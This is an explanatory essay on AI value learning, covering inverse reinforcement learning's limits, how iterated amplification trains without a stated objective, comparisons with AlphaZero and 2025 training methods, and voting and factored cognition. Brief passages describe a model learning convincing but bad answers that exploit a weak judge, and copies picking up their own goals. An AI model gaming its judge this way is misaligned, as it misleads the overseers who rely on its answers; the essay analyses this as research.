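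This might well handle many ordinary mistakes, but it assumes that thinking for longer leads to a definite answer. A committee whose members want different things may reach different compromises depending on who speaks first, and the same may be true of one person with conflicting desires. The scholars studying the aliens would also bring their own assumptions about what counts as a mistake. Finally, there is no obvious way to check the result. We can test a program's prediction of what the patient will do tomorrow by waiting, but no later observation reveals that it has misidentified what the patient really wants.

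A more ambitious version explains biases as good uses of limited brainpower in the environments where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this looks extremely hard in practice and assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not.

A further difficulty is that behaviour alone doesn't determine both what people want and what they believe. The patient might take the homeopathic pill because they think it works, or because they know it doesn't and like the ritual. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that economists often deal with this by assuming "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The review calls this a strong assumption, and it is wrong for this patient if they think the pill works and it doesn't.

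*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) offers a more hopeful view. People value many things as means to other things they value, so an AI that knows some of a person's values can infer others. For example, it could work out that somebody would hate an unprecedented catastrophe because it would destroy things they are known to care about. This is a good reason to think that an AI wouldn't have to learn each value separately. But the inference assumes that people are rational about means and ends, and that the AI is right about the values it starts from. These are normative assumptions too, so the argument doesn't conflict with the theorem.

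### Settling for less

An AI might be useful without knowing what people ultimately want. Christiano distinguished two aims in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. In ambitious value learning, the AI learns your preferences about the very long term well enough to keep pursuing your goals if you died tomorrow. In narrow value learning, it learns, for example, that you want an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or to fix a bug without adding new ones. It may correct what you would recognise as errors, but it doesn't pursue wildly different short-term goals for the sake of your deeper values.

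Narrow learning avoids cases where people have no settled view. *What is narrow value learning?* notes that we may not even have developed the criteria for judging a situation nobody has met before. The drawback is that people will eventually want AI to make plans much better than their own, and correcting obvious mistakes won't produce those.

Christiano thought the narrow approach would go further than it seemed, partly because people's short-term goals include some very general ones, such as gaining resources, understanding the world better and staying in effective control of their AI systems. An AI could pursue these goals with all its ingenuity and leave the final decisions to its users. It could also remove errors from people's thinking while they worked out what they really wanted, since many such errors defeat people's immediate goals. And people with good assistants might be able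 to make sophisticated plans themselves.

The AI could also ask its users whenever it is unsure. In the easy goal inference problem, asking adds no information because the AI already knows what the person would do in every situation. In real life, asking gives the AI new data, and believing the answers is a normative assumption that most of us would usually accept. But people's reports about their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people are partly blind to their own biases. Asking is probably good enough for choosing snacks, but a person may not have an answer to report about a transit system or a new kind of society.

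A reader of Christiano's post suggested that where preferences are unclear, the AI should maximise the person's agency, even if this predictably satisfies their preferences less well. This seems a sensible default, and it resembles Christiano's point about staying in control. But it still requires a robust idea of control that excludes the mere appearance of it. Manipulation is also hard to define. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an AI manipulates people when it pushes them into situations where they act very badly by their own reward function, but a program can't apply that test without already having the reward function.

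### How accurate does the behavioural model have to be?

No behavioural model is perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct one gives a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) studied this mathematically in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order.

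They first show that if people are Boltzmann-rational, and the program knows the environment and how much people discount the future, it will learn a reward function at distance 0 from the true one. This holds even if the program is wrong about β, as long as β is positive. In the snack example, a program that wrongly doubled β would halve the estimated gap between crisps and apples but would still rank crisps above apples.

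Other errors are much more serious. For a wide class of models that includes the Boltzmann one, an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour can produce a reward function that is almost as wrong as possible. For example, if a person picks crisps 50.1% of the time, a tiny error could turn this into 49.9% and reverse the inferred preference. That reversal may not matter much, because somebody so evenly balanced may hardly care which snack they get, and the distance does not account for how strong a preference is.

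Errors about discounting are harder to dismiss. Suppose a program assumes that people value a reward one step away at 98% of an immediate one. Add to the reward function a bonus of 980 for entering some room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. The penalty is worth 980 in advance, so the two cancel. The program predicts the same behaviour with or without them, so it can't rule out that the person's reward function contains them. But if the true figure is 99%, the penalty is worth 990 in advance, and the program may have learned a reward function with a net penalty of 10 for entering the room. Multiplying both the bonus and the penalty by a thousand makes the net penalty a thousand times larger too. Skalse and Abate prove that even the smallest error in the discount rate makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they regard as very large. The same is true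 of any error about how the environment responds to actions.

These are worst cases. A program that excluded such strange bonuses might do much better, provided it did not also exclude the true reward function. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this, and say that a different measure of distance or a more probabilistic definition of robustness might also give milder results. Their longer 2024 paper cites experiments by Chan and colleagues from 2021, in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors but better models reduced them. So improving the models is worthwhile, even if no amount of improvement comes with a guarantee.

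Other research has replaced the ideal reasoner with something closer to a human, generally with discouraging results:

- People seem to discount the future hyperbolically, which means they are especially impatient about short delays. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that the behaviour of such people generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the best course of action for them.
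- *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning what is good for them. If a program knows only that their average performance will approach the best possible, it can infer their favourite action in each situation but not how they rank the others. It can infer more if they are Boltzmann-rational, but a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know exactly how good every option is.

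*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines people who misperceive results. For example, a patient might take a remedy that works half the time, notice every success, but mistake 40% of the failures for successes. The remedy would then seem to work 70% of the time. If the patient misjudges every remedy in the same way, they will make the same choices as an unbiased patient in a world where the remedies really do work as often as the biased patient believes. An observer who sees only the choices cannot tell which patient is biased.

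Intervening can help. In their model of confirmation bias, people ignore bad news more as they become more confident. An observer can therefore test for the bias by making a person's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person will give up on it, but a sufficiently confident biased person will persist. If the person is confident enough at the start, a finite run of failures can provably distinguish the two with as little error as the observer likes. But the observer has to know in advance what form the bias might take, and the same test can fail for a bias that doesn't depend on confidence. The result lets an observer choose between two specified theories of a person, which is much easier than finding the right theory among all those that fit.

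### Doing without a model of mistakes

In their 2018 paper on iterated amplification, Christiano and colleagues accept that a possible rival, inverse reinforcement learning, could in principle learn reward functions for tasks beyond human ability. But it would need a model of human cognition accurate enough to predict what people would prefer if their cognitive limits were relaxed. They describe such a model as extremely complex and "not identifiable, because we never observe the ground truth about human preferences". They present amplification as an alternative that doesn't require anyone to specify such a model.

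Amplification treats the person's own decisions as the standard and tries to improve them by giving the person more help, whereas inverse reinforcement learning would try to subtract the mistakes. The snack buyer, for example, could first get good answers about how each snack would taste and how they would feel an hour later, and nobody would have to decide which of the three explanations was right.

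Iterated amplification does seem to avoid the specification problem, as claimed. It doesn't need a model of human mistakes, but it can still copy them. If the buyer hears all the answers and still takes the crisps only because they are next to the till, the model in training will learn to do the same.

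## How does iterated amplification train a model without a stated objective?

In iterated amplification, a human expert, H, works with several copies of the model being trained, X. Christiano and colleagues call this combined system Amplify^H(X). X learns from the system's answers as an ordinary model would learn from H's answers alone.

In the amplification step, H and the copies produce better answers than X gives alone, but slowly, because each answer takes a person's time and several runs of the model. In the distillation step, X learns to give the same answers directly, so they take less time and computation.

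The loss measures only how far the answers of the model, X, are from those of the amplified system. Its formula is the same whether the questions are about arithmetic or economic policy, and it doesn't describe what makes an answer good, so that standard has to come from the human, H.

### Four processes

In the 2018 version, X is a question-answering system and learns by supervised learning. Four processes run at the same time:

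1. H answers questions with the help of X. Given a question Q, H writes a subquestion, a copy of X answers it, and H takes the answer into account in writing the next subquestion. After a fixed number of subquestions, H writes an answer A to the original question. The developers store the whole transcript.
2. A second model, H′, learns to predict H's decisions in these transcripts, meaning which subquestion H asks next and what final answer H gives.
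3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with the help of X. This time the developers keep only each question and its final answer.
4. X learns to predict these final answers from the questions alone.

H′ greatly reduces the work H has to do. X may need millions of examples, more than any person could write. H′ needs far fewer because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers. In the 2018 experiments, it needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to H for each task, though H was a short program rather than a person.

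H′ has to keep learning throughout training, because it predicts how H reacts to answers from X, and those answers keep changing. At the start X's answers are nonsense, and a sensible H ignores them. If H′ learned only from those early transcripts, it might go on ignoring X long after X had become useful. Later, X might give fluent answers with occasional subtle mistakes, and H′ can learn how H handles these only from transcripts in which H encounters them. H therefore has to keep recording new transcripts throughout training.

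X's training target also changes as X learns, because X imitates a system that contains copies of itself. Christiano and colleagues made the target more stable by generating answers with a running average of X's recent versions, and their early experiments suggested that this made training more stable too.

Each amplified answer takes between three and ten calls to both X and H′. X trains on each answer about ten times, so the total computation is only about double that of training on ready-made correct answers. Doubling the computation would miss Christiano's target of near-equal efficiency, but the comparison is a little unfair to amplification because the tasks he ultimately cares about have no ready-made correct answers.

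### Thirteen steps by hand

One of the test tasks is small enough to do by hand. A permutation s of the numbers 1 to 8 sends each number to one of the eight and never sends two numbers to the same place. For example:

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s(x) | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Suppose the question is where 13 applications of s send the number 1, or s^13(1) for short. H can look up one entry of the table at a time and always gets the correct entry. H also has two rules for splitting a question about many steps:

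- s^(2k)(x) = s^k(s^k(x)) for an even number of steps
- s^(2k+1)(x) = s(s^k(s^k(x))) for an odd number of steps

Since 13 is twice 6 plus 1, s^13(x) = s(s^6(s^6(x))). In the same way, s^6(x) = s^3(s^3(x)) and s^3(x) = s(s(s(x))). X cannot answer any of these questions at first, but H can compute two or three steps without X's help.

| Round | How H answers the new questions | Example | What X can answer after training |
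|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two or three look-ups, without X | s^3(1) = 2, by way of 4 and 7 | Up to 3 steps |
| 2 | Two questions to X, plus a look-up for odd numbers | s^6(1) = s^3(s^3(1)) = s^3(2) = 3 | Up to 7 steps |
| 3 | Two questions to X, plus a look-up for odd numbers | s^13(1) = s(s^6(s^6(1))) = s(s^6(3)) = s(8) = 5 | Up to 15 steps |

Two more rounds bring X to 63 steps, the most the task requires. If H had to split every question into single steps, s^13 would take 13 look-ups and s^63 would take 63, which is no better than following the table one step at a time. With distillation, once X has learned the shorter cases, H needs at most two questions and one look-up.

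Real training has no separate rounds, and X gradually learns to answer longer questions as its answers to shorter ones become reliable. Errors build up as the questions get longer. H needs two correct six-step answers to work out s^13, and if X gets 95% of six-step questions right and its errors are independent, H will receive both only about 90% of the time. X learns from H's answers and will usually be slightly less accurate than H, so its answers about 13 steps can't become reliable until its answers about six steps are very reliable.

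### Which questions to train on

X can only be expected to answer the kinds of question it was trained on. If the developers trained it only on 13-step questions, H would ask X about s^6, get nonsense back and have nothing useful to teach X about s^13. The training questions therefore have to cover every subquestion that H might ask, and every subquestion of those, down to the ones H can answer alone.

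The mix of short and long questions also matters, because the answers to longer questions all depend on the answers to the shortest ones. Christiano and colleagues made five ranges of step counts equally likely (2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63), so a fifth of the questions involved two or three steps. If they had drawn the number of steps evenly from 2 to 63, only about 3% of the questions would have involved two or three steps, and more than half would have involved 32 or more.

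This was easy because they knew exactly which subquestions their rules would produce. In realistic use, developers would start with the questions people care about and would have to work out which subquestions H is likely to ask. They could add subquestions from H's transcripts to the training set, but H will ask different ones as X improves, so they would have to update the set regularly. X also has a limited capacity to learn, and a badly chosen set could waste much of it on subquestions that hardly matter.

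### X need not copy the steps

X is trained only on the question and the final answer, not on how H split the question, so it can learn any procedure that gets from one to the other. In the example, the number 1 returns to itself after eight steps, so 13 steps lead to the same number as five. A network might learn this shortcut without being shown it.

Christiano and colleagues consider this freedom important. People can often divide a problem into easier parts, but solving the parts separately may be much less efficient than thinking about the problem as a whole. H's decomposition can be inefficient as long as it produces good training data, because X can then find a better method. The drawback is that someone could check every step H took on a question and still not know how X answers it.

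### Where the objective is

Suppose H mistakenly leaves the last look-up out of the rule for odd numbers. H's version of s^3 then moves only two steps, s^6 moves four and s^13 moves eight. Eight steps bring the number 1 back to where it started, so X learns that s^13(1) is 1. X's loss can fall to zero, and none of the four processes will reveal that the right answer was 5.

The researchers would have noticed wrong answers in 2018 because they could calculate the right ones separately. Nobody can do that for a transit plan, so H's way of splitting questions and combining answers is the only definition of a good answer that X gets. This is what Christiano and colleagues mean when they call the objective implicit in how H coordinates the copies.

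For questions about policy, combining answers also involves value judgements. The authors hope that X will learn these as it learns the facts. Ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, needs a reward function in advance.

H has to be reliable from the start, because mistakes on easy questions affect all the harder questions that depend on them. Once X is capable enough, H might ask it to suggest the subquestions. H's influence would then be less direct, because part of the standard would come from what X had learned earlier. If H is careless early on, the resulting errors could be hard to correct.

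### The same loop with a fixed score

Researchers had already used a very similar loop to play board games. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) called theirs Expert Iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. The "apprentice" is a neural network that picks a move quickly. The "expert" is a tree search that looks ahead through possible continuations, using the apprentice to decide which ones to explore. The apprentice plays against itself to produce positions, the expert finds a good move in each, and a new apprentice learns to predict the expert's choices. The new apprentice then guides the expert's next search.

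One test of this used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The search simulated 10,000 games before each move. Without searching, a network trained to imitate it won 87 of 162 games against it. With the network guiding it, the search beat the unguided version in 97% of games. Using the network doubled the time each search took, but giving the unguided search the same extra time for more simulations raised its win rate only from 50% to 56%.

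Anthony and colleagues point out that how fast such a system learns depends on how much better the expert is than the apprentice and how far the next apprentice falls short of the expert. The same should apply to iterated amplification, which stalls if H adds little to X's answers or if X fails to learn what H adds.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used the same kind of loop for Go, and Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended it to other games as AlphaZero. For each position, AlphaZero's network produces a list of move probabilities *p* and an estimate *v* of the final result. A search turns *p* into a better list, π. After the game, the rules give the actual result *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then reduces

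(*z* − *v*)² − π · log *p*,

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The second term is the distillation step, since it makes the network's probabilities more like those from the search. The first term makes the estimate of the result more like the real result. AlphaZero started from random play, overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, and lost none of the 100 games in their match.

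Christiano compared iterated amplification to AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. X corresponds to the network, and H's work with the copies corresponds to the search. In both cases the model learns to produce the results of a slow process directly, which makes that process more powerful the next time it runs.

Iterated amplification has no counterpart to the result *z*. Somebody wins a finished game of Go even if both players move at random, so even a useless network gets accurate information about which positions are good. A useless X can't get such information from its own answers, only from the questions H can answer alone and any facts H can look up. A reply in the comments on Christiano's post accepted that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded and more likely to be stable, and gave this as part of the motivation for the experiments. Mistakes in AlphaZero's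 search also tend to be corrected because they lose games, whereas nothing would ever reveal H's mistake about odd numbers.

But a fixed score helps only if it is the right one. Christiano expected a system using AlphaGo Zero's search to pursue a simple real-world goal not to stay aligned, which is the problem of optimising a proxy. OpenAI said that Expert Iteration reinforces an existing training signal, while iterated amplification builds one from scratch.

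### Imitation or reward

X can learn from the amplified system in two ways. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, uses the name "imitative amplification" for the version in which X copies the system's answers, as in the 2018 experiments. In "approval-based amplification", X writes an answer and the amplified system judges it. H might ask copies of X whether the cost estimate in a transit plan is realistic and whether the plan leaves out any part of the city, and then give the plan a score. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, changes the model's parameters in proportion to

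*r*(*A*) × ∇ log *p*(*A*),

where *r*(*A*) is the score for answer *A*, *p*(*A*) is the probability that X gives this answer, and ∇ marks the change in the parameters that would raise log *p*(*A*) fastest. X writes the answer one word at a time but gets the score only at the end. Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to use a reward, although they tested only imitation.

Imitation is probably quicker when H's answers are good and X can reproduce them, because X doesn't have to find good answers by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019) says imitation should also produce fewer surprises, since it uses only processes that people have demonstrated.

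When the amplified system is too capable for X to copy exactly, X will make some errors, and an imitation loss may not reflect which ones matter. In a small example from the Hex experiments, Anthony and colleagues trained two networks to imitate the same search. One learned only which move the search chose, and the other learned how much of the search went to each move, which shows when two moves were nearly as good. The networks failed to predict the chosen move about equally often (47.0% and 47.7%). But the second was stronger by about 50 Elo points, enough to win roughly 57% of games between them, because fewer of its errors were serious.

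A reward avoids some of this, since X can give any answer the amplified system rates highly. Hubinger adds that judging is usually easier than producing. A planner may recognise a clever bus route that they would never have thought of, and approval-based amplification can teach X to suggest such routes. It can also teach X to write bad proposals that sound convincing. The developers will find out if these fail quickly when somebody tries them, but if they take years to fail, as a transit system might, training by reward will look better than it is.

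In the comments on William_S's post, Wei Dai worried that long training would eventually find and reinforce an answer that exploits a weakness in the judge. William_S agreed but thought imitation had the same problem. H can generate thousands of possible answers, ask copies of X to rate them and return the highest-rated one, and an X that imitated this would also learn the answers that fool the raters.

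Wei Dai and Rohin Shah replied that this is hardly imitation in the usual sense. If H searches only a little because searching harder seems dangerous, X should copy the answers from that limited search. I think they are right about the word "imitation", but William_S's point still matters for anyone using the method. Imitation only limits the search if H limits it, and he suspected this would be hard to do without making the system less capable. He saw ways to make the judge harder to fool, such as having it check more carefully as the number of candidate answers grows, but he didn't claim that anyone had shown they would work.

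Training can also combine the two versions. Suppose X is learning to play a video game. A reward could train X to choose actions, with the amplified system judging each one. X could learn to make those judgements by imitating H, who begins by asking for the most useful information about what the action would do. A reward for useful information could train X to answer that question. William_S was most optimistic about mixtures of this kind.

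### Training methods of 2025 and 2026

Developers of language models now use several methods that also improve a model's answers and then train the model on the improved answers. These methods differ mostly in where the standard for a better answer comes from.

| Method | What is amplified | What the model distils | Who supplies the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | X's own answer, through H's questions to several copies | H's final answer | H, by splitting questions and combining answers |
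| AlphaZero | The network's first choice of move, through search | The moves the search prefers | The rules of the game |
| Reinforcement learning on checked answers | A single attempt, through many attempts and a checker | The kinds of attempt that pass | Whoever writes the answer key or the tests |
| Training on a model's own longer reasoning | A quick answer, through more reasoning, often after reinforcement learning | The better responses | Usually a checker, otherwise the model's existing judgement |
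| AI graders with written principles | A single reply, through comparison with others | The kinds of reply the grader prefers | The authors of the principles, and the grader's reading of them |

Reinforcement learning on checked answers became prominent in January 2025 with the R1 models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to an updated passage in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek trained R1-Zero entirely with rewards from fixed rules. Some rules rewarded correct answers, which a program can verify by comparing them with an answer key or by running code. Others rewarded following a required format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a similar check in its evaluations, where a program extracts the final answer to a mathematics problem and uses algebra software to help compare it with the correct one.

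A checker can amplify a weak model. If a model solves a problem on 10% of attempts, at least one of 16 independent attempts will succeed about 81% of the time. The checker can pick out the successes, and training makes attempts like them more common. But if all 16 attempts fail, the checker has nothing to pick out. In iterated amplification, H could still make progress by breaking the problem into parts.

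People also supply opposite things in the two methods. DeepSeek's researchers supplied correct answers but no examples of the reasoning behind them, while H supplies the reasoning steps and has no answer key. Checked answers therefore work well for mathematics and much programming, but they don't help with a transit plan. Even in programming, checked answers are only as reliable as the tests, as METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests.

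*GLM-4.5* (2025) describes another Chinese model, whose developers alternated between reward and imitation in a loop that looks more like Christiano's. They used it to train the model for agent tasks, in which a model uses software tools over many steps. They started with a model trained on example responses and improved it by reinforcement learning. When progress levelled off, or after a certain number of training steps, they replaced the original examples with the improved model's own responses and used these to train a better starting model. Reinforcement learning then resumed on harder tasks. They adopted this "self-distillation" because reinforcement learning on agent tasks is slow.

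Here the amplification comes from reinforcement learning, so the reward still sets the standard, even for details like formatting. If the model writes a tool command in the wrong format, the attempt ends with a reward of zero. A model that imitates responses containing pages of reasoning also learns to write pages of reasoning, whereas X learns to give H's final answer without the work that led to it.

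Developers also train small models on the reasoning of large ones. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) reports that this takes less compute than applying reinforcement learning to the small models directly, and is notably more effective. It is distillation without iteration, since the small model doesn't then help the large one produce better reasoning. Developers often have another model tidy up the reasoning first. Some researchers argue that the structure of the reasoning may matter even more than its correctness. A small model can therefore learn a useful way of working from examples that contain mistakes, but treating such examples as a standard of truth would be risky.

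A purer version would let a model reason for a long time and then train it to give the same conclusion immediately, without any checker. Christiano's 2017 post suggested something close to this. He thought "thinking longer" might make a system both more capable and more aligned, provided it was close enough to aligned at the start. That starting point would matter a great deal, because the standard would be the model's own idea of good reasoning, and H would no longer be there to correct it.

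AI graders come closest to approval-based amplification. Anthropic introduced a well-known version, constitutional AI, in 2022. In its reinforcement learning stage, a language model reads a written principle and two replies to the same request, then picks the reply that fits the principle better. Another model learns to predict these choices and supplies the reward for training the chatbot. In the last stage of training the full R1, DeepSeek also added rewards for helpfulness and safety from a learned model of preferences, because fixed rules can't check those qualities.

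The people who write the principles do state an objective, but only in words. A principle that favours the long-term interests of a city's residents doesn't settle whether a new tram line serves them, so most of its meaning depends on the grader's judgement. The grader usually works alone. If it could query copies of the model about passenger numbers, building costs and the effect on each neighbourhood, and a person demonstrated how to weigh the answers, the result would be very close to what Christiano proposed.

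## How can many limited judgements add up to a better decision than any one person's?

A group can combine its members' judgements by voting or by dividing the work. When a jury votes, every juror answers the same question. When a newspaper checks a long article, one person may check the names and another the figures, and an editor then decides whether to print it. Iterated amplification relies mainly on dividing the work, since a person who can't judge a transit plan learns little from the guesses of a thousand others who can't judge it either. But divided work can go wrong at many steps, and voting might make each step more reliable.

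### Voting and shared mistakes

Suppose three planners each have a 70% chance of picking the better of two transit designs, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one planner's mistake doesn't make the others more likely to be wrong. All three will be right 34.3% of the time and exactly two will be right 44.1% of the time, so the majority will be right 78.4% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, extends this to larger groups. If every voter is right more than half the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Voting does harm if the planners are usually wrong. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

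Copies of one model are not independent in this sense. They share the same parameters and training data, so a question that misleads one copy will usually mislead the others. If the copies always give identical answers, a thousand of them are no better than one. Chatbots normally pick their words with some randomness, so copies can disagree, but voting may still improve accuracy very little. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on three out of every five questions and 40% of the time on the other two, which are misleading. Its average is 70%, the same as each planner's.

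| Number of votes | Majority of independent planners | Majority of copies of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 72.4% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 69.8% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 60% |

When very many copies of a model vote, the majority answer is the model's most common answer. On misleading questions, where that answer is wrong, the vote is always wrong, even when a single copy would sometimes have been right by luck. *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks* treats shared errors as the main limit on using language models to check answers.

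Developers can try to make the voters less alike. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a series of small language models, each mainly on the parts of answers that earlier models had got wrong. They then combined the models' predictions one word fragment at a time, giving more weight to the more accurate models. Results improved by up to 4% on questions like those in training and by up to 6% on less familiar or harder ones. The gains were modest, and finding the earlier models' mistakes requires correct answers, which nobody has for transit plans.

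Agreement between voters is also weaker evidence that they are right when there are few possible answers. *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, by McAllister, Sun and Vouk, distinguishes agreement from correctness in systems where several versions of a program vote. On a yes-or-no question, any two wrong versions must agree. If the answer is a number from 1 to 64 and each faulty version outputs a wrong number at random, two of them will agree only once in 63 times on average.

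A group can also vote on the parts of a question. Suppose a city should build a tram line only if it would both cost less than the alternative and carry more passengers, and that both claims are true. Each of 1,000 planners has an independent 70% chance of being right about each claim. A large majority will be right about each claim, but only about 49% of the planners will believe both, so a vote on the tram line itself will probably fail. MacIver (2019) shows that this can happen whenever the planners' accuracy on each claim is between 50% and about 71%, though he wonders whether people who usually reach the wrong conclusion deserve to be called reliable. The city would do better to vote on each claim and then combine the results, which is a simple way of dividing the work.

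### Choosing between two transit designs

Christiano and colleagues use a choice between two transit designs to show how a human expert, H, could divide a decision among copies of X, the model being trained. H starts with three subquestions, and copies of X can help divide each of them further.

| Subquestion | Facts to find | Value judgement in combining them |
|---|---|---|
| Which design is more useful? | Current travel, capacity on busy routes, speeds, waiting times, delays | How much a benefit to one group of passengers counts against a benefit to another |
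| Which design costs less? | Costs of comparable projects, maintenance, disruption from building, interest rates | How much money now is worth compared with money later |
| What could go wrong? | Possible problems with each design, and how likely they are | Which risks the city is willing to accept |

Suppose the designs are a tram line and a bus network. Copies of X look at comparable projects and estimate that the trams would cost $600 million to build and $20 million a year to run, while the buses would cost $200 million and $45 million. The trams would cost $400 million more to build but save $25 million a year. Over 30 years, those savings are worth about $560 million today if the city discounts future money at 2% a year, but only about $344 million if it uses 6%, so the trams are cheaper overall only at the lower rate. Copies of X can find out what interest the city pays on its debt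 and what the money could earn elsewhere, but H also has to decide how much weight to give to the city's future residents.

Which option is more useful may also depend on H's values. The trams might save 40,000 commuters six minutes a day, and the buses might save 10,000 people in outlying districts 20 minutes a day. The trams save more time in total, 240,000 minutes to 200,000. But if H thinks a minute should count for 50% more when people have no other way to travel, the buses score higher, 300,000 to 240,000.

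Nobody has to read everything to make this decision. Even if a design document runs to a hundred pages, H can ask about its largest risks after reading only small parts of it. Christiano and colleagues hope that H can keep dividing such a question until each piece depends on a few isolated facts.

The answers to the subquestions have to rest on the same assumptions. If one copy assumes a tram every five minutes when it estimates passenger numbers, and another assumes a tram every ten minutes when it estimates costs, each estimate may be correct for its own timetable, but the comparison will still be wrong. H can prevent this by settling the timetable first and including it in both subquestions, but only if H realises that both answers depend on it.

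### Are copies easier to manage than people?

Coordinating copies of X is a lot like managing a team, and Christiano and colleagues expect it to be easier in three ways:

- The help only has to be slight. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, X still has something to learn from their answers, whereas a company that hired ten people to do 10% more work would soon go out of business.
- The copies can work one after another. Many tasks are hard to do in parallel, and a human team with a deadline can't have nine people waiting for the tenth.
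- The copies have no competing interests. Developers train them only to answer the question, so H doesn't have to deal with office politics or offer anyone a bonus.

They add that human organisations often do much better than individuals despite all these difficulties.

Small gains could add up quickly. If every round of training kept a full 10% gain, X would be about 2.6 times as good after ten rounds. But the gains may not continue, because a method of coordination that helps a weak X may not help a strong one. Training also has to ensure that the copies have no competing interests, since a copy that had picked up its own goals might not cooperate well with the others.

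Factories and markets show that people can divide some kinds of work extremely well. Critics of amplification, some of whom have worked in technology companies, think design and research are harder to divide. In their experience, even a start-up of 20 people who all want it to succeed has serious trouble coordinating. Suppose a tram line has a signalling problem that the city could solve most cheaply by moving a stop. A signalling engineer who knows nothing about the stops won't suggest this, and a route planner won't know there is a problem. Good teams deal with this by constantly explaining things to each other, until everyone understands a large part of the project. If the critics are right, a manager can't replace ten people working for a month with 100 people working for three days each.

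Defenders reply that much of economic theory attributes the inefficiency of organisations to conflicts of interest, which copies wouldn't have. Copies could also learn a complicated way of working together once, while a company has to teach it to every new employee. And a group of copies could be far larger than any company. The critics doubt that size would help, since bureaucracies generally seem to get worse as they grow. They add that people with a shared goal still need to find out what problems a change would cause their colleagues.

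The critics are probably right that shared goals don't remove most of the difficulty. But much of their evidence is about efficiency, and inefficiency is acceptable in amplification as long as the result is good. A group of 100 can always do at least as well as its best member by letting that person do the whole job. It is harder to tell whether a group can do better than any one member when no member does a large part of the work.

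### The factored cognition hypothesis

*Factored Cognition* describes a project by Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, to find out whether people can solve difficult problems by combining small contributions from individuals "who don't know the big picture". The factored cognition hypothesis is that hard thinking in general can be split up this way.

Ought begins with the questions you could answer in 15 minutes with a computer. These include many that take a little research, but probably not one about a field of physics you have never heard of. Now suppose you can give up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that you get their answers immediately. Together, the group does about 25 hours of thinking. If each copy has 100 copies to help it too, the total is about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. With one more level, it is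 over 250,000 hours. But nobody has thought about the problem for more than 15 minutes, and it isn't obvious that a million people who have just started can replace one who has worked on it for years.

In principle, a group of people who each work for 15 minutes can run any computer program by hand, given enough assistants, because each person only has to follow simple rules. To multiply 47 by 36, for example, you could ask one assistant for 47 × 30 and another for 47 × 6, then add 1,410 and 282. So if the group fails at a problem, it is because people with 15 minutes each can't work out what the right steps are.

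Christiano and colleagues make a milder assumption, that H and several copies of X can do better than one copy, which may already be very capable. But this has to remain true in every round, from an untrained model to one that can design a transit system. Since everything X learns comes from what H and earlier copies worked out, the whole series works only if something close to the factored cognition hypothesis is true, at least for the tasks people want done. H could have a day instead of 15 minutes, so the pieces can be larger than Ought's.

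Some skills are hard to split into steps because people can't say how they use them. A native speaker can tell at once whether two sentences contradict each other, but would find it much harder to design a series of tiny steps that reaches the same judgement, starting with the meaning of each pair of phrases. H can often avoid this problem by making the judgement directly and letting X imitate it. That works well for skills H already has, but it doesn't produce a skill better than H's. Even a fully divided task requires some judgement of this kind, because H eventually has to read the answers and reach a conclusion directly.

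Other problems seem to need someone who can see the whole. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan was famous for finding results he could not explain step by step. A large group might reach the same results more slowly, perhaps by proposing many formulas and checking each one. The slowness wouldn't matter much, since X learns only from the final answers, but the group has to find the results at least some of the time for X to have anything to learn from. Although checking a formula is often easy to divide into smaller tasks, coming up with a promising one may not be.

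Learning a new concept may also take longer than any one helper has. Christiano raised this difficulty himself in 2016. He imagined asking people who have one day each and have never seen calculus to write a very good textbook on general relativity. Probably none of them could understand the theory by the end of the day, so the understanding would have to be spread across many people, who would somehow need to write sentences that explained it correctly. One could try to write down every concept in enough detail that people could use it without understanding it, but researchers spent decades trying to write down human knowledge for computers and found it very hard. Ought has an advantage over those researchers because it can accept methods that are far too slow to run in practice, as long as a model can learn to imitate the results.

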